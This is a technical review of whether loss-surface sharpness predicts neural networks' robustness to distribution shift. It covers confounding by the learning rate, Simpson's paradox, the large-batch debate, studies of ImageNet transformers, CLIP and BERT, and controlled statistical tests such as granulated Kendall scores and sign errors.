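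Taori and colleagues' results suggest that such gains often don't carry over to other kinds of shifted data. Their collection included 86 models that used a specific robustness technique, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. Robustness to artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts only weakly at best. A sharpness measure that predicts accuracy on noisy images might therefore fail to predict accuracy on new photographs.

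### Different robustness scores can rank models differently

Even with the training settings and test images fixed, the choice of score can decide which model counts as more robust. Take two invented models, and suppose that the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 75% for A and 67% for B:

| | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 92% | |
| In-distribution accuracy | 94% | 90% | |
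| Shifted accuracy | 76% | 70% | A |
| Shift gap (training − shifted) | 24 points | 22 points | B |
| Clean-to-shifted drop (in-distribution − shifted) | 18 points | 20 points | A |
| Effective robustness | +1 point | +3 points | B |

If B is the flatter model, flatness looks harmful when robustness is measured by shifted accuracy or the drop, and helpful when it is measured by the shift gap or effective robustness. B has the better shift gap only because it fits the training data less well, which is why Nakai and colleagues' choice of target matters. B has higher effective robustness because the line gives a lower expected shifted accuracy for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy. A is still the better choice for a user who cares about the number of correct answers on shifted images.

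Real models also show this conflict. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on the worst frame from short stretches of video. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one of these tests. To check whether the training helped in absolute terms, they also computed relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with a technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. This averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the models scored above the line even though they got more of the shifted images wrong.

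Some studies use "out-of-distribution performance" to mean how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, not how well it classifies them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined detection in 56 image classifiers. Up to an ordinary accuracy of 76.2%, that of a standard ResNet-50, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detection (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so a training setting that makes a network more accurate need not make it better at detecting unfamiliar images.

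## How a shared cause produces a false correlation

When the learning rate is a confounder, the sign of the correlation between sharpness and shifted accuracy depends on whether a higher rate helps or hurts accuracy. A higher rate often helps when training a network from scratch and can hurt when fine-tuning a pretrained one, so flat networks can look robust in some studies and fragile in others.

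### A worked example with twelve networks

Suppose an experimenter trains twelve networks from scratch by full-batch gradient descent, four at each of three learning rates. Within each group, the networks differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. λmax settles near 2/η, so average sharpness is 200, 100 and 50 from the lowest learning rate to the highest. The four seeds change sharpness by −6, −2, +2 and +6. Average error on shifted data falls from 30% to 27% to 24% as the learning rate rises, and the same four seeds change it by −0.3, +0.9, −0.9 and +0.3 percentage points.

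In a second experiment, the networks start from pretrained weights. Sharpness comes out the same, but now a higher learning rate damages useful features, so the average error rises from 24% to 27% and then to 30%.

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Shifted error, from scratch (%) | Shifted error, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 194, 198, 202, 206 | 29.7, 30.9, 29.1, 30.3 | 23.7, 24.9, 23.1, 24.3 |
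| 0.02 | 94, 98, 102, 106 | 26.7, 27.9, 26.1, 27.3 | 26.7, 27.9, 26.1, 27.3 |
| 0.04 | 44, 48, 52, 56 | 23.7, 24.9, 23.1, 24.3 | 29.7, 30.9, 29.1, 30.3 |

Sharpness does not help in choosing between networks with the same learning rate. The four networks at each learning rate form six pairs. In three pairs the sharper network makes more errors (194 and 198, 194 and 206, 202 and 206), and in the other three it makes fewer. Kendall's τ is therefore (3 − 3)/6 = 0 at every learning rate, in both experiments.

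All twelve networks together make 66 pairs. The 18 pairs with equal learning rates still cancel out, nine against nine. The other 48 pairs compare networks with different learning rates. When the networks train from scratch, the one with the lower rate is always sharper and always makes more errors, so all 48 pairs agree:

τ from scratch = (48 + 9 − 9)/66 = 48/66 ≈ 0.73

With fine-tuning, the sharper network of each such pair makes fewer errors:

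τ fine-tuned = (9 − 9 − 48)/66 = −48/66 ≈ −0.73

The learning rate alone produces both correlations. An experimenter who saw only the first pooled result would conclude that flat networks are robust, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite.

A significance test does not protect against this mistake. If sharpness and error were unrelated in twelve independent networks, a τ this far from zero would turn up about once in a thousand experiments. The test correctly rules out chance, but it cannot detect that a shared cause produced the correlation.

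More seeds don't help much either. With 100 seeds per learning rate, and the same cancellation within each rate, the pooled τ is still 0.67. Spreading the networks over more learning rates makes the false correlation stronger. If each of the twelve networks had its own rate and error fell steadily as the rate rose, τ would be 1, and there would be no networks with the same rate to compare, so nothing in the data would reveal the problem. Collections of models from a random search over training settings often have this form.

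### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A trend within several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In the example above, the groups show no trend within themselves, and combining them creates one.

Pooling can also reverse a real trend. Keep the fine-tuned networks but change the seeds' effects on error to −0.9, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.9 points. Now the flatter network makes fewer errors in every pair with equal learning rates, so τ is 1 within each group. The 48 pairs with different rates still go the other way, and the pooled correlation is

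τ = (18 − 48)/66 ≈ −0.45

At every learning rate, flatter networks do better than sharper ones trained in the same way, but they do worse when networks from all learning rates are pooled. The correlation reverses because the pooled data mostly reflect differences between learning rates.

The pooled correlation reflects a real effect of sharpness if the learning rate affects error only by changing sharpness. It is misleading if the learning rate acts by another route, such as changing which features the network uses. The pooled numbers would look the same in both cases.

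Comparing seeds at a fixed learning rate can help, but the comparison is often weak. In the networks trained from scratch, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers sharpness by 100 units and error by 3 points, or 0.03 points per unit. Networks trained at the same rate differ in sharpness by at most 12 units, which at that ratio would change error by at most 0.36 points. Errors at a single rate vary by 1.8 points, so four seeds per rate could easily miss a real effect.

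The change of sign between the two experiments is more informative. Sharpness takes the same values in both, so if the learning rate acted only through sharpness, flatness would have to reduce errors in one experiment and increase them in the other. That is possible, but then flatness would not make networks robust in general.

### The large-batch dispute

The first well-known case of this problem involved batch size. It concerned in-distribution accuracy, not accuracy under shift.

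Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. They used Adam and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the largest rise in loss when each weight w could change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), then divided that rise by one plus the loss and multiplied by 100.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
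|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch networks were less accurate and far sharper in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues concluded that large batches generalise poorly because they lead to sharp minima, and that the noise of small batches helps training escape such minima.

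They supported this with a second experiment, in which they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs started from early epochs ended up sharp and inaccurate, while those started later ended up flatter and more accurate. But the number of small-batch epochs may have affected sharpness and accuracy separately, so this experiment has the same weakness as the first.

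However, their attempts to repair large-batch training showed that accuracy could recover without flatness. With data augmentation, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% with large batches and 63.1% with small ones, although the large-batch network still had a sharpness of 271. Another repair took several small steps on each batch while penalising movement away from the starting weights. It raised the speech network's large-batch accuracy from 59.5% to 61.9%, but the network's sharpness also rose, from 311 to 928.

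#### What else changed with the batch size

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. At the same learning rate, larger batches give less noisy steps and fewer of them per epoch. The networks also used batch normalisation, probably with averages over the whole batch. If so, the two batch sizes had slightly different training objectives.

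Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, corrected these differences one after another. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the wide ResNet). To keep the noise in each step the same, they first raised the learning rate in proportion to √B, which is a factor of about 5.7 for most of the networks. Next they computed the batch-normalisation averages over groups of 128 examples. Finally they trained for as many updates as the small-batch network had received, which usually meant 32 times as many epochs. Each column after "Large batch" adds one correction to those before it:

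| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Small normalisation groups | Equal number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
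| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The gap for the ResNet-44 was 6.7 points. The higher learning rate recovered 3.2 of them, the normalisation groups 1.2 and the extra updates 2.6, which put the large-batch network slightly ahead. The learning rate alone closed between 41% and 60% of the gap in five of the six networks, and 16% in the wide ResNet. These shares might differ if the corrections came in another order.

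It is surprising that extra updates helped, because Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues found that training longer at the high initial learning rate improved final accuracy even when validation accuracy seemed to have levelled off, though the improvement appeared only after the learning rate dropped.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, closed the gap on ImageNet without any extra epochs. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs at each batch size:

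| Batch size | Learning rate | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (scaled by the square root of the batch size) | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (scaled in proportion to the batch size) | 23.74% |

The same increase in batch size raises the error by 18 points or by 0.14 points, depending on the learning rate. The best result also required a warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate over the first five epochs. Without it, the error was 24.84%, and the training error was also about 2 points higher. Goyal and colleagues therefore attributed the higher error to difficulty fitting the training data rather than to poor generalisation. Above a batch size of 8,192, accuracy fell even with a warm-up and a learning rate scaled in proportion to batch size.

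Shallue and colleagues ran the largest test, training 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data and optimiser. They tuned the learning rate and usually the momentum separately for each batch size, in most cases with 100 trials, and found no evidence that larger batches reduce accuracy on new data. The best learning rate did not consistently scale with the batch size or with its square root, so a study that tunes at one batch size and uses either rule for the others gives the tuned batch size an advantage.

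The best batch size can also depend on the training budget. Small batches do better when the number of epochs is fixed, because they allow more updates, while large batches do better when the number of updates is fixed, because the network trains on more examples. On two small image datasets, Shallue and colleagues trained until accuracy had almost stopped improving, and the remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be noise.

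They did find one sign that the noise of small batches acts as a regulariser. With batches above 16,384, their ResNet-50 could not reach 25% error on ImageNet within the training budget unless they used label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly less certain labels. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones.

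These results show that the batch size itself need not reduce accuracy, but they do not settle whether sharpness matters. Raising the learning rate also lowers the limit on λmax, so the repaired networks may have been flatter, but none of the three studies measured their sharpness. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that flat minima help. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and argued that a network needs many updates to move far enough to reach a wide minimum.

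### Vision transformers on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the question to shifted data and larger networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, because changing either one changes the loss surface. In all their results, a positive τ means flatter networks made fewer errors.

Their first collection consists of 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. These cover every combination of seven augmentation schemes, two strengths of weight decay, two learning rates for a final stage of training, and the presence or absence of dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers. Their errors on ordinary test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The table shows τ for four versions of adaptive sharpness, with a radius of 0.002 for the worst case and 0.1 for the average case:

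| Sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, raw logits | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| Worst case, normalised logits | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Average case, raw logits | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 |
| Average case, normalised logits | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Flatter networks did better, worse or about the same, depending on how sharpness was defined. The training settings help to explain this. When Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted normalised worst-case sharpness against error, the networks trained with dropout and stochastic depth formed one cluster and those trained without them formed another. The clusters differed in sharpness but not clearly in error, so sharpness reflected a training setting that was of little use for predicting accuracy. Within each cluster, networks trained with stronger weight decay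 fairly consistently made fewer errors on the three shifted test sets, but sharpness did not reflect this.

A second collection used the same grid of settings but started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Two of the networks had failed, leaving 54. For normalised average-case sharpness, τ fell from 0.44 to −0.12 on ImageNet and from 0.39 to −0.14 on ImageNet-R. For normalised worst-case sharpness, it fell from about 0.1 to almost −0.5 on both. The measures and architecture were also the same, so a correlation found with one pretraining dataset may not hold for another.

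Pooling the two collections adds another shared cause, the pretraining data. The networks pretrained on the larger dataset were more accurate and had much higher worst-case sharpness.

### Fine-tuned CLIP models

The clearest negative correlations come from 72 CLIP models, made up of one original model and 71 fine-tuned versions. The researchers who fine-tuned them had chosen the learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation at random. For worst-case adaptive sharpness at a radius of 0.002, τ was:

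| Logits | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| Normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |

Sharpness and error were almost unrelated on ordinary ImageNet images, but flatter models made more errors on the shifted images. This result depends less on how sharpness is defined than the result for the vision transformers does. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured worst-case and average-case sharpness, with raw and normalised logits, at three radii each. On each of the three shifted test sets, 11 of the 12 correlations were negative, and the strongest was −0.67.

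As in the worked example, models with higher learning rates tended to be flatter and to make more errors on shifted data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate caused both. They could not test this by comparing models with the same learning rate, because the random search had not produced clearly defined groups. The explanation is plausible because separate fine-tuning experiments on CLIP show that a high learning rate can reduce accuracy on shifted data. But the number of epochs varied too, and longer fine-tuning could also move the weights further from the original model. Separating these influences would require fine-tuning several models at each learning rate with everything else fixed.

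A negative correlation is no better evidence of causation than a positive one. The CLIP results contradict the claim that flatter models are always more robust, since they show that sharp models can be more robust than flat ones. But they do not show that making a model sharper would make it more robust. Neither do the results for the regularised networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues found to be both sharper and more robust.

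### Subgroups of CIFAR-10 networks

The ImageNet networks differ from those in older sharpness studies in architecture, dataset and how closely they fit their training data. To test whether these differences explained the weak correlations, Andriushchenko and colleagues used their 200 CIFAR-10 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers trained on the same data, again keeping only networks with at most 1% training error. For each network, they drew the learning rate at random from a hundredfold range and chose one of three SAM settings, including one with SAM off. They used mixup for about half of the networks and strong augmentation for about half.

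The last two choices divide each collection into four subgroups. Within each subgroup of ResNets, flatter networks made fewer errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. This correlation was strong for several definitions of sharpness, and strongest for worst-case adaptive sharpness with normalised logits and a small radius. Across all the ResNets, τ for that measure was only 0.30, and with raw logits it was −0.36, because augmentation and mixup changed sharpness and error in ways that did not fit the trend within subgroups. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling subgroups weakens or reverses a trend found within them.

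On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the subgroups overlapped more and many of the correlations were noticeably weaker than on ordinary images.

The trend within subgroups could reflect a shared cause, the learning rate, rather than a benefit of flatness. Fixing augmentation and mixup within each subgroup removes those two confounders, but the learning rate still varied widely. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially within subgroups, and higher rates can also improve the accuracy of ResNets trained from scratch. Each subgroup may therefore resemble the worked example's first experiment, in which the learning rate alone produced a τ of 0.73.

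Across all the vision transformers, each of the 48 combinations of definition and radius gave a negative τ on ordinary images, from −0.04 to −0.68, and 47 did on corrupted images. Within subgroups, a consistent correlation appeared only among networks trained with augmentation. In that group, flatter networks were more accurate under several definitions, and higher learning rates improved accuracy. Without augmentation, the learning rate still changed sharpness but had no visible effect on error, and the flatter networks were no more accurate.

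A shared cause would produce this pattern, because sharpness would then predict error only where the learning rate affects error. If sharpness had a strong effect of its own, the differences in sharpness among the networks without augmentation should have changed their error too. The evidence is limited, however, because it concerns in-distribution accuracy and few transformers met the 1% limit on training error.

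The 1% limit on training error may also have created correlations between the settings. Augmentation and mixup make the training data harder to fit, so fewer learning rates would have brought the training error below 1% when both were in use. The experimenters drew the settings independently, but among the networks that met the limit, the learning rate could be related to augmentation and mixup.

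Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested their weak hypothesis, that the flattest networks do well. For two definitions of sharpness, the flattest ResNets were the most accurate, but some almost equally flat ones were much less accurate. The flattest vision transformers were never the most accurate. Using the gap between training and test error instead of test error made little difference to these conclusions. The CIFAR-10 networks had almost zero training error, so the two measures were nearly equal, and in the ImageNet collections τ changed only slightly.

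Varying more training settings does not necessarily strengthen the evidence. The learning rate, batch size and momentum all change the noise in training, as does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. If a study varies all four and finds a correlation each time, that noise may be the shared cause in every case.

### Fifty BERT models that differ only in their seed

Keeping all the training settings fixed removes them as shared causes. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with BERT, a pretrained language model that other researchers had fine-tuned 100 times with identical settings. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples.

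The task, called MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All the models were about equally accurate on ordinary test examples, but they differed greatly on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts such as counting shared words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" use the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. No difference in hyperparameters could explain this variation in shifted accuracy.

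Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of the models at random. For worst-case adaptive sharpness at a radius of 0.0005, τ between sharpness and error was at most 0.04 on ordinary test examples. This is effectively zero, since chance alone typically produces a τ of about 0.1 in either direction for 50 unrelated pairs of values. On the three parts of HANS, τ ranged from −0.07 to −0.24, so the flatter models were, if anything, slightly worse. With the settings fixed, this measure gave no sign that flatter models were more robust.

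Average-case sharpness gave a different result. On the part of HANS with shared words, τ reached −0.58 with raw logits and −0.48 with normalised ones, both at a radius of 0.2. Correlations this strong are very unlikely to be due to chance, even among the 48 the study computed for BERT. Training settings cannot explain them either, because every model had the same settings. On another part of HANS, τ for the same two measures was positive, at 0.16 and 0.24.

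Fixed settings do not rule out every shared cause. Some seeds may have produced models that relied heavily on shared words, which could have changed both the loss surface and the errors on HANS. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test this, so it remains unclear why the flatter models did so much worse by this measure.

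## Statistical controls for training settings

When a training setting may affect both sharpness and accuracy, researchers can control for it by comparing only networks that share the setting. They have developed this idea into a series of stricter tests. Most results concern ordinary test performance, but one large study applied the tests to corrupted images.

### Comparing networks within groups

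Stratifying a collection of networks means splitting it into groups that share a setting and computing Kendall's τ inside each group:

stratified τ = average of the τ values within the groups

Take six invented networks, one for each combination of three learning rates with weight decay off or on. The errors are on shifted data.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
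| 0.01 | sharpness 180, error 30% | sharpness 195, error 28% |
| 0.02 | sharpness 90, error 27% | sharpness 98, error 25% |
| 0.04 | sharpness 45, error 24% | sharpness 49, error 22% |

The six networks form 15 pairs. The sharper network makes more errors in the 12 pairs with different learning rates. It makes fewer in the three pairs with the same learning rate, because weight decay raises sharpness here but lowers the error. The pooled τ is therefore (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

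Stratifying by learning rate gives τ = −1 in every group, whereas stratifying by weight decay gives τ = 1. Neither result shows whether sharpness affects error. Within a learning-rate group, the networks differ only in weight decay, which may cause the differences in both sharpness and error. Within a weight-decay group, the learning rate may do the same.

Removing both confounders requires several networks in each cell of the table, differing only in their random seed. This quickly takes a lot of compute, because seven settings with three values each give 2,187 combinations, and each combination needs several networks.

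### The granulated Kendall score

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold. For each setting i, they compared networks that differed only in that setting:

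ψᵢ = average of τ over all groups in which only setting i varies

Ψ = average of ψᵢ over all the settings

The granulated Kendall score, Ψ, averages ψ across settings, giving each setting equal weight however many pairs it contributes. In the grid above, ψ is 1 for learning rate and −1 for weight decay, so Ψ is 0. The pooled τ was 0.6 only because most pairs differed in learning rate.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. In their collection of networks, it would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

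A high ψ for learning rate means that sharpness correctly predicts which learning rate works better. This can be useful, but it does not show that sharpness is the reason, because the score does not remove confounding by the setting that varies.

Sharpness-based measures did best overall among the more than 40 that Jiang and colleagues tested. The outcome was the ordinary generalisation gap.

### Conditional mutual information

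Jiang and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a measure through which a training setting affects the gap from one that only changes with the setting. Their second test measures how much information the sharpness ranking gives about the gap ranking once some settings are known.

Draw two networks in random order from a group that shares the chosen settings. Let a record which of them is sharper, and let b record which has the larger gap. Then

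conditional mutual information = average over groups of Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of a and b. The result is 0 if a says nothing about b, and 1 bit if a determines b completely. To make the values comparable, Jiang and colleagues divide by the uncertainty in b. They try conditioning on different settings, up to two at a time, and keep the lowest value, so a measure cannot score well just by tracking one or two settings.

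Mutual information does not show whether sharper networks make more errors or fewer. If the grid above is split by learning rate, the sharper network always makes fewer errors. Knowing which network is sharper therefore determines which makes more errors, and the score is 1 bit, the maximum. A measure that is always wrong gets the same score as one that is always right, so the test needs a signed correlation as well.

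Holding two settings fixed leaves the other five as possible confounders. The test also assumes that settings affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the network. Even if that is true, sharpness could pass the test because it correlates with the property that matters.

### The worst-case sign error

The average Ψ can be high even when a measure fails completely for one setting. If a measure ranked networks perfectly along six settings and in reverse order along a seventh, Ψ would be (6 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.71. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore argue, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, that a theory of generalisation should be judged by the setting where it performs worst.

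They call each controlled comparison an environment, such as a change of learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 with everything else fixed. For two networks in an environment,

sign error = ½ × (1 − sign(difference in sharpness) × sign(difference in gap))

This is 0 if the sharper network has the larger gap, 1 if it has the smaller gap, and ½ for a tie. The error for an environment is the average over its pairs of networks, and

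worst-case sign error = largest average sign error in any environment

In the six-network grid, nine pairs differ in exactly one setting. The six that differ in learning rate have a sign error of 0, and the three that differ in weight decay have a sign error of 1. The average sign error over the nine pairs is ⅓, which is better than guessing, but the worst case is 1.

Dziugaite and colleagues applied this test to 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples. Each measure had at least one environment in which all its predictions were wrong. The outcome they measured was again in-distribution generalization.

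The study then looked at each setting separately. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training examples, but all had trouble with changes in width and depth. When the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others, including those based on sharpness.

The largest of thousands of noisy averages will often be high by chance, so the test needs a filter for noise. Nakai and colleagues, who use the same approach, give the following weight to a pair whose gaps differ by d when the test set has n images:

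weight = larger of 0 and (1 − 2e^(−nd²/2))² − 0.5

With 10,000 test images, a difference of 1 percentage point gets no weight, 2 points get 0.03 and 3 points get 0.46. As written, however, the formula gives almost full weight to pairs that barely differ, because the expression in brackets is close to −1 when d is close to zero, and squaring makes it positive. The filter works as intended only if negative values in the brackets are replaced with zero before squaring.

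Sharpness can fail the test and still have a causal effect on error, because the test shows only whether sharpness reliably predicts error. For example, weight decay might raise sharpness, which slightly increases error, but also reduce error more strongly through another mechanism. The sharper network would then make fewer errors in every such pair, even though sharpness itself increased the error.

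### Controlled comparisons on corrupted images

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) was an early attempt to extend this kind of study to shifted data. It compared possible predictors of accuracy on unfamiliar domains, such as a new artistic style. Measures based on Fisher information, which is closely related to curvature when a network fits its data well, were among the better predictors.

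Nakai and colleagues ran a much more controlled study, with 40 measures and 12,975 finished training runs. They used three convolutional architectures: a three-layer network (SimpleCNN), a residual network (ResNetV2-32) and Network in Network (NiN), which places small fully connected networks inside its convolutional layers. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and seed for all three. For NiN, they also varied depth and width. The learning rate covered a hundredfold range for SimpleCNN and ResNetV2-32 and a tenfold range for NiN.

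The networks were tested on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a sequence of gradually perturbed frames. The main correlations for CIFAR-10-P used Gaussian noise at a single severity.

The study's basic sharpness measure is the rise in each mini-batch's loss after one step of fixed length along the gradient of that loss. It neither scales the step to the size of each weight nor normalises the logits, so weight size, confidence and slope can all affect it. A second measure, which the study calls "adaptive sharpness", is the largest rise in loss relative to the radius, across several radii. Unlike the measure other studies call by that name, it is not scaled to the weights.

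The main outcome was the shift gap, but Nakai and colleagues also computed the drop from clean to shifted test accuracy. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

shift gap = ordinary generalisation gap + clean-to-shifted drop

The table gives the average τ between basic sharpness and each part on CIFAR-10-C when only the learning rate or only the weight decay varied. A positive value means flatter networks had smaller gaps or drops.

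| Network, setting varied | Ordinary gap | Clean-to-shifted drop | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, learning rate | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| SimpleCNN, weight decay | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ResNetV2-32, learning rate | 0.60 | −0.52 | 0.21 |
| ResNetV2-32, weight decay | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| NiN, learning rate | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| NiN, weight decay | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Sharpness correlated positively but modestly with the shift gap in all six cases. Even the highest τ, 0.34, means that sharpness ranked only about two thirds of the pairs correctly if there were no ties, compared with half for guessing.

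For ResNetV2-32, the apparent relationship between flatness and robustness depends on the outcome measured. As the learning rate varied, flatter networks had smaller ordinary gaps but lost more accuracy when the images were corrupted. The shift gap combines these opposite trends into a weak positive one. Reporting only the shift gap would suggest that flatter networks were slightly more robust, whereas the clean-to-shifted drop suggests they were less robust.

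Reliability also depended on which setting varied. For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, many of the 40 measures had average sign errors near or above 0.5 when the learning rate changed, which is about chance or worse. More of them were reliable when weight decay changed. Basic sharpness did better than most measures when the learning rate changed, and its τ was almost the same for both settings. But a good ranking across learning rates is weak evidence for a causal effect, because the learning rate is the main suspected confounder.

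Averaged over the three architectures, the granulated score Ψ for sharpness on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P was 0.19 and 0.29 for the shift gap, but only 0.09 and 0.16 for the clean-to-shifted drop.

### Choosing a network by its sharpness

Nakai and colleagues also tested whether sharpness helps someone choose a network before seeing any shifted data. They grouped the runs into 26 candidate sets, each with one architecture, one hyperparameter sweep and one shifted test set. A selector, such as "take the flattest network", picked one run from each set. They scored the choice by

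normalised regret = (shift gap of the chosen run − smallest gap) ÷ (largest gap − smallest gap)

If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 30 points and the chosen run has a gap of 22, the regret is 0.2. Regret is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst.

The main analysis kept only runs with a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left 9,682 of the 12,975. Nakai and colleagues had not specified this cutoff in advance, so they repeated the analysis without it:

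| Selector | Mean regret, training loss ≤ 0.01 | Mean regret, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance of weights from their starting point | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

In the first row, "sharpness" is the largest rise in loss over several random perturbations, each scaled to the spread of the weights in its layer. In the second row, it is the basic measure.

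Choosing runs by sharpness was clearly better than choosing at random, but its advantage over choosing by clean validation accuracy is uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap (0.097 to 0.196 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy), and they may be too narrow because they treat the candidate sets as independent although many share the same trained networks. Choosing by sharpness found one of the best 20% of runs in 62% of the sets, compared with 58% for validation accuracy.

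The contest rewards a small shift gap, which a network can achieve by fitting its training data poorly. The cutoff largely removes this problem. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 gets at most 1.4% of its training examples wrong. Training accuracies among these runs therefore differ by no more than 1.4 points, and the network with the smallest gap must be nearly as accurate on the shifted images as the best one. Without the cutoff, this isn't guaranteed, and the larger advantage of some measures may come from selecting networks that underfit.

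### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues ask whether sharpness predicts better when paired with a measure of complexity, meaning the network's size or effective capacity. The idea comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected error using both how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights and how far those weights are from a reference chosen beforehand.

Jiang and colleagues had combined sharpness and the size of the weights into single formulas, whose granulated scores were only 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues suspected that fixing a formula had thrown information away. Their alternative compares two networks only if one is both flatter and less complex than the other:

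Pareto contradiction rate = pairs in which the flatter, simpler network has the larger gap ÷ all pairs in which one network is flatter and simpler

Guessing gives a rate of 50%, and a perfect pair of measures gives 0%. Pairs in which one network is flatter but more complex do not count. Cheng and colleagues also fit a linear regression:

gap = β₀ + β₁ × sharpness + β₂ × complexity + residual

They report R², the share of variation in the gap that the regression explains, and check that β₁ and β₂ are positive, as the theory predicts.

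The study tested 16 combinations, pairing each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, all with adaptive sharpness. To show how much the size of the perturbation mattered in networks without batch normalisation, the table gives contradiction rates with sharpness measured by the Hessian trace or by a version of it for large perturbations. In that version, each weight changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of half the weight's size.

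| Network | Complexity measure | Rate, tiny perturbations | Rate, large perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Size of the weights | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Size of the outputs | 4.1% | 1.5% |
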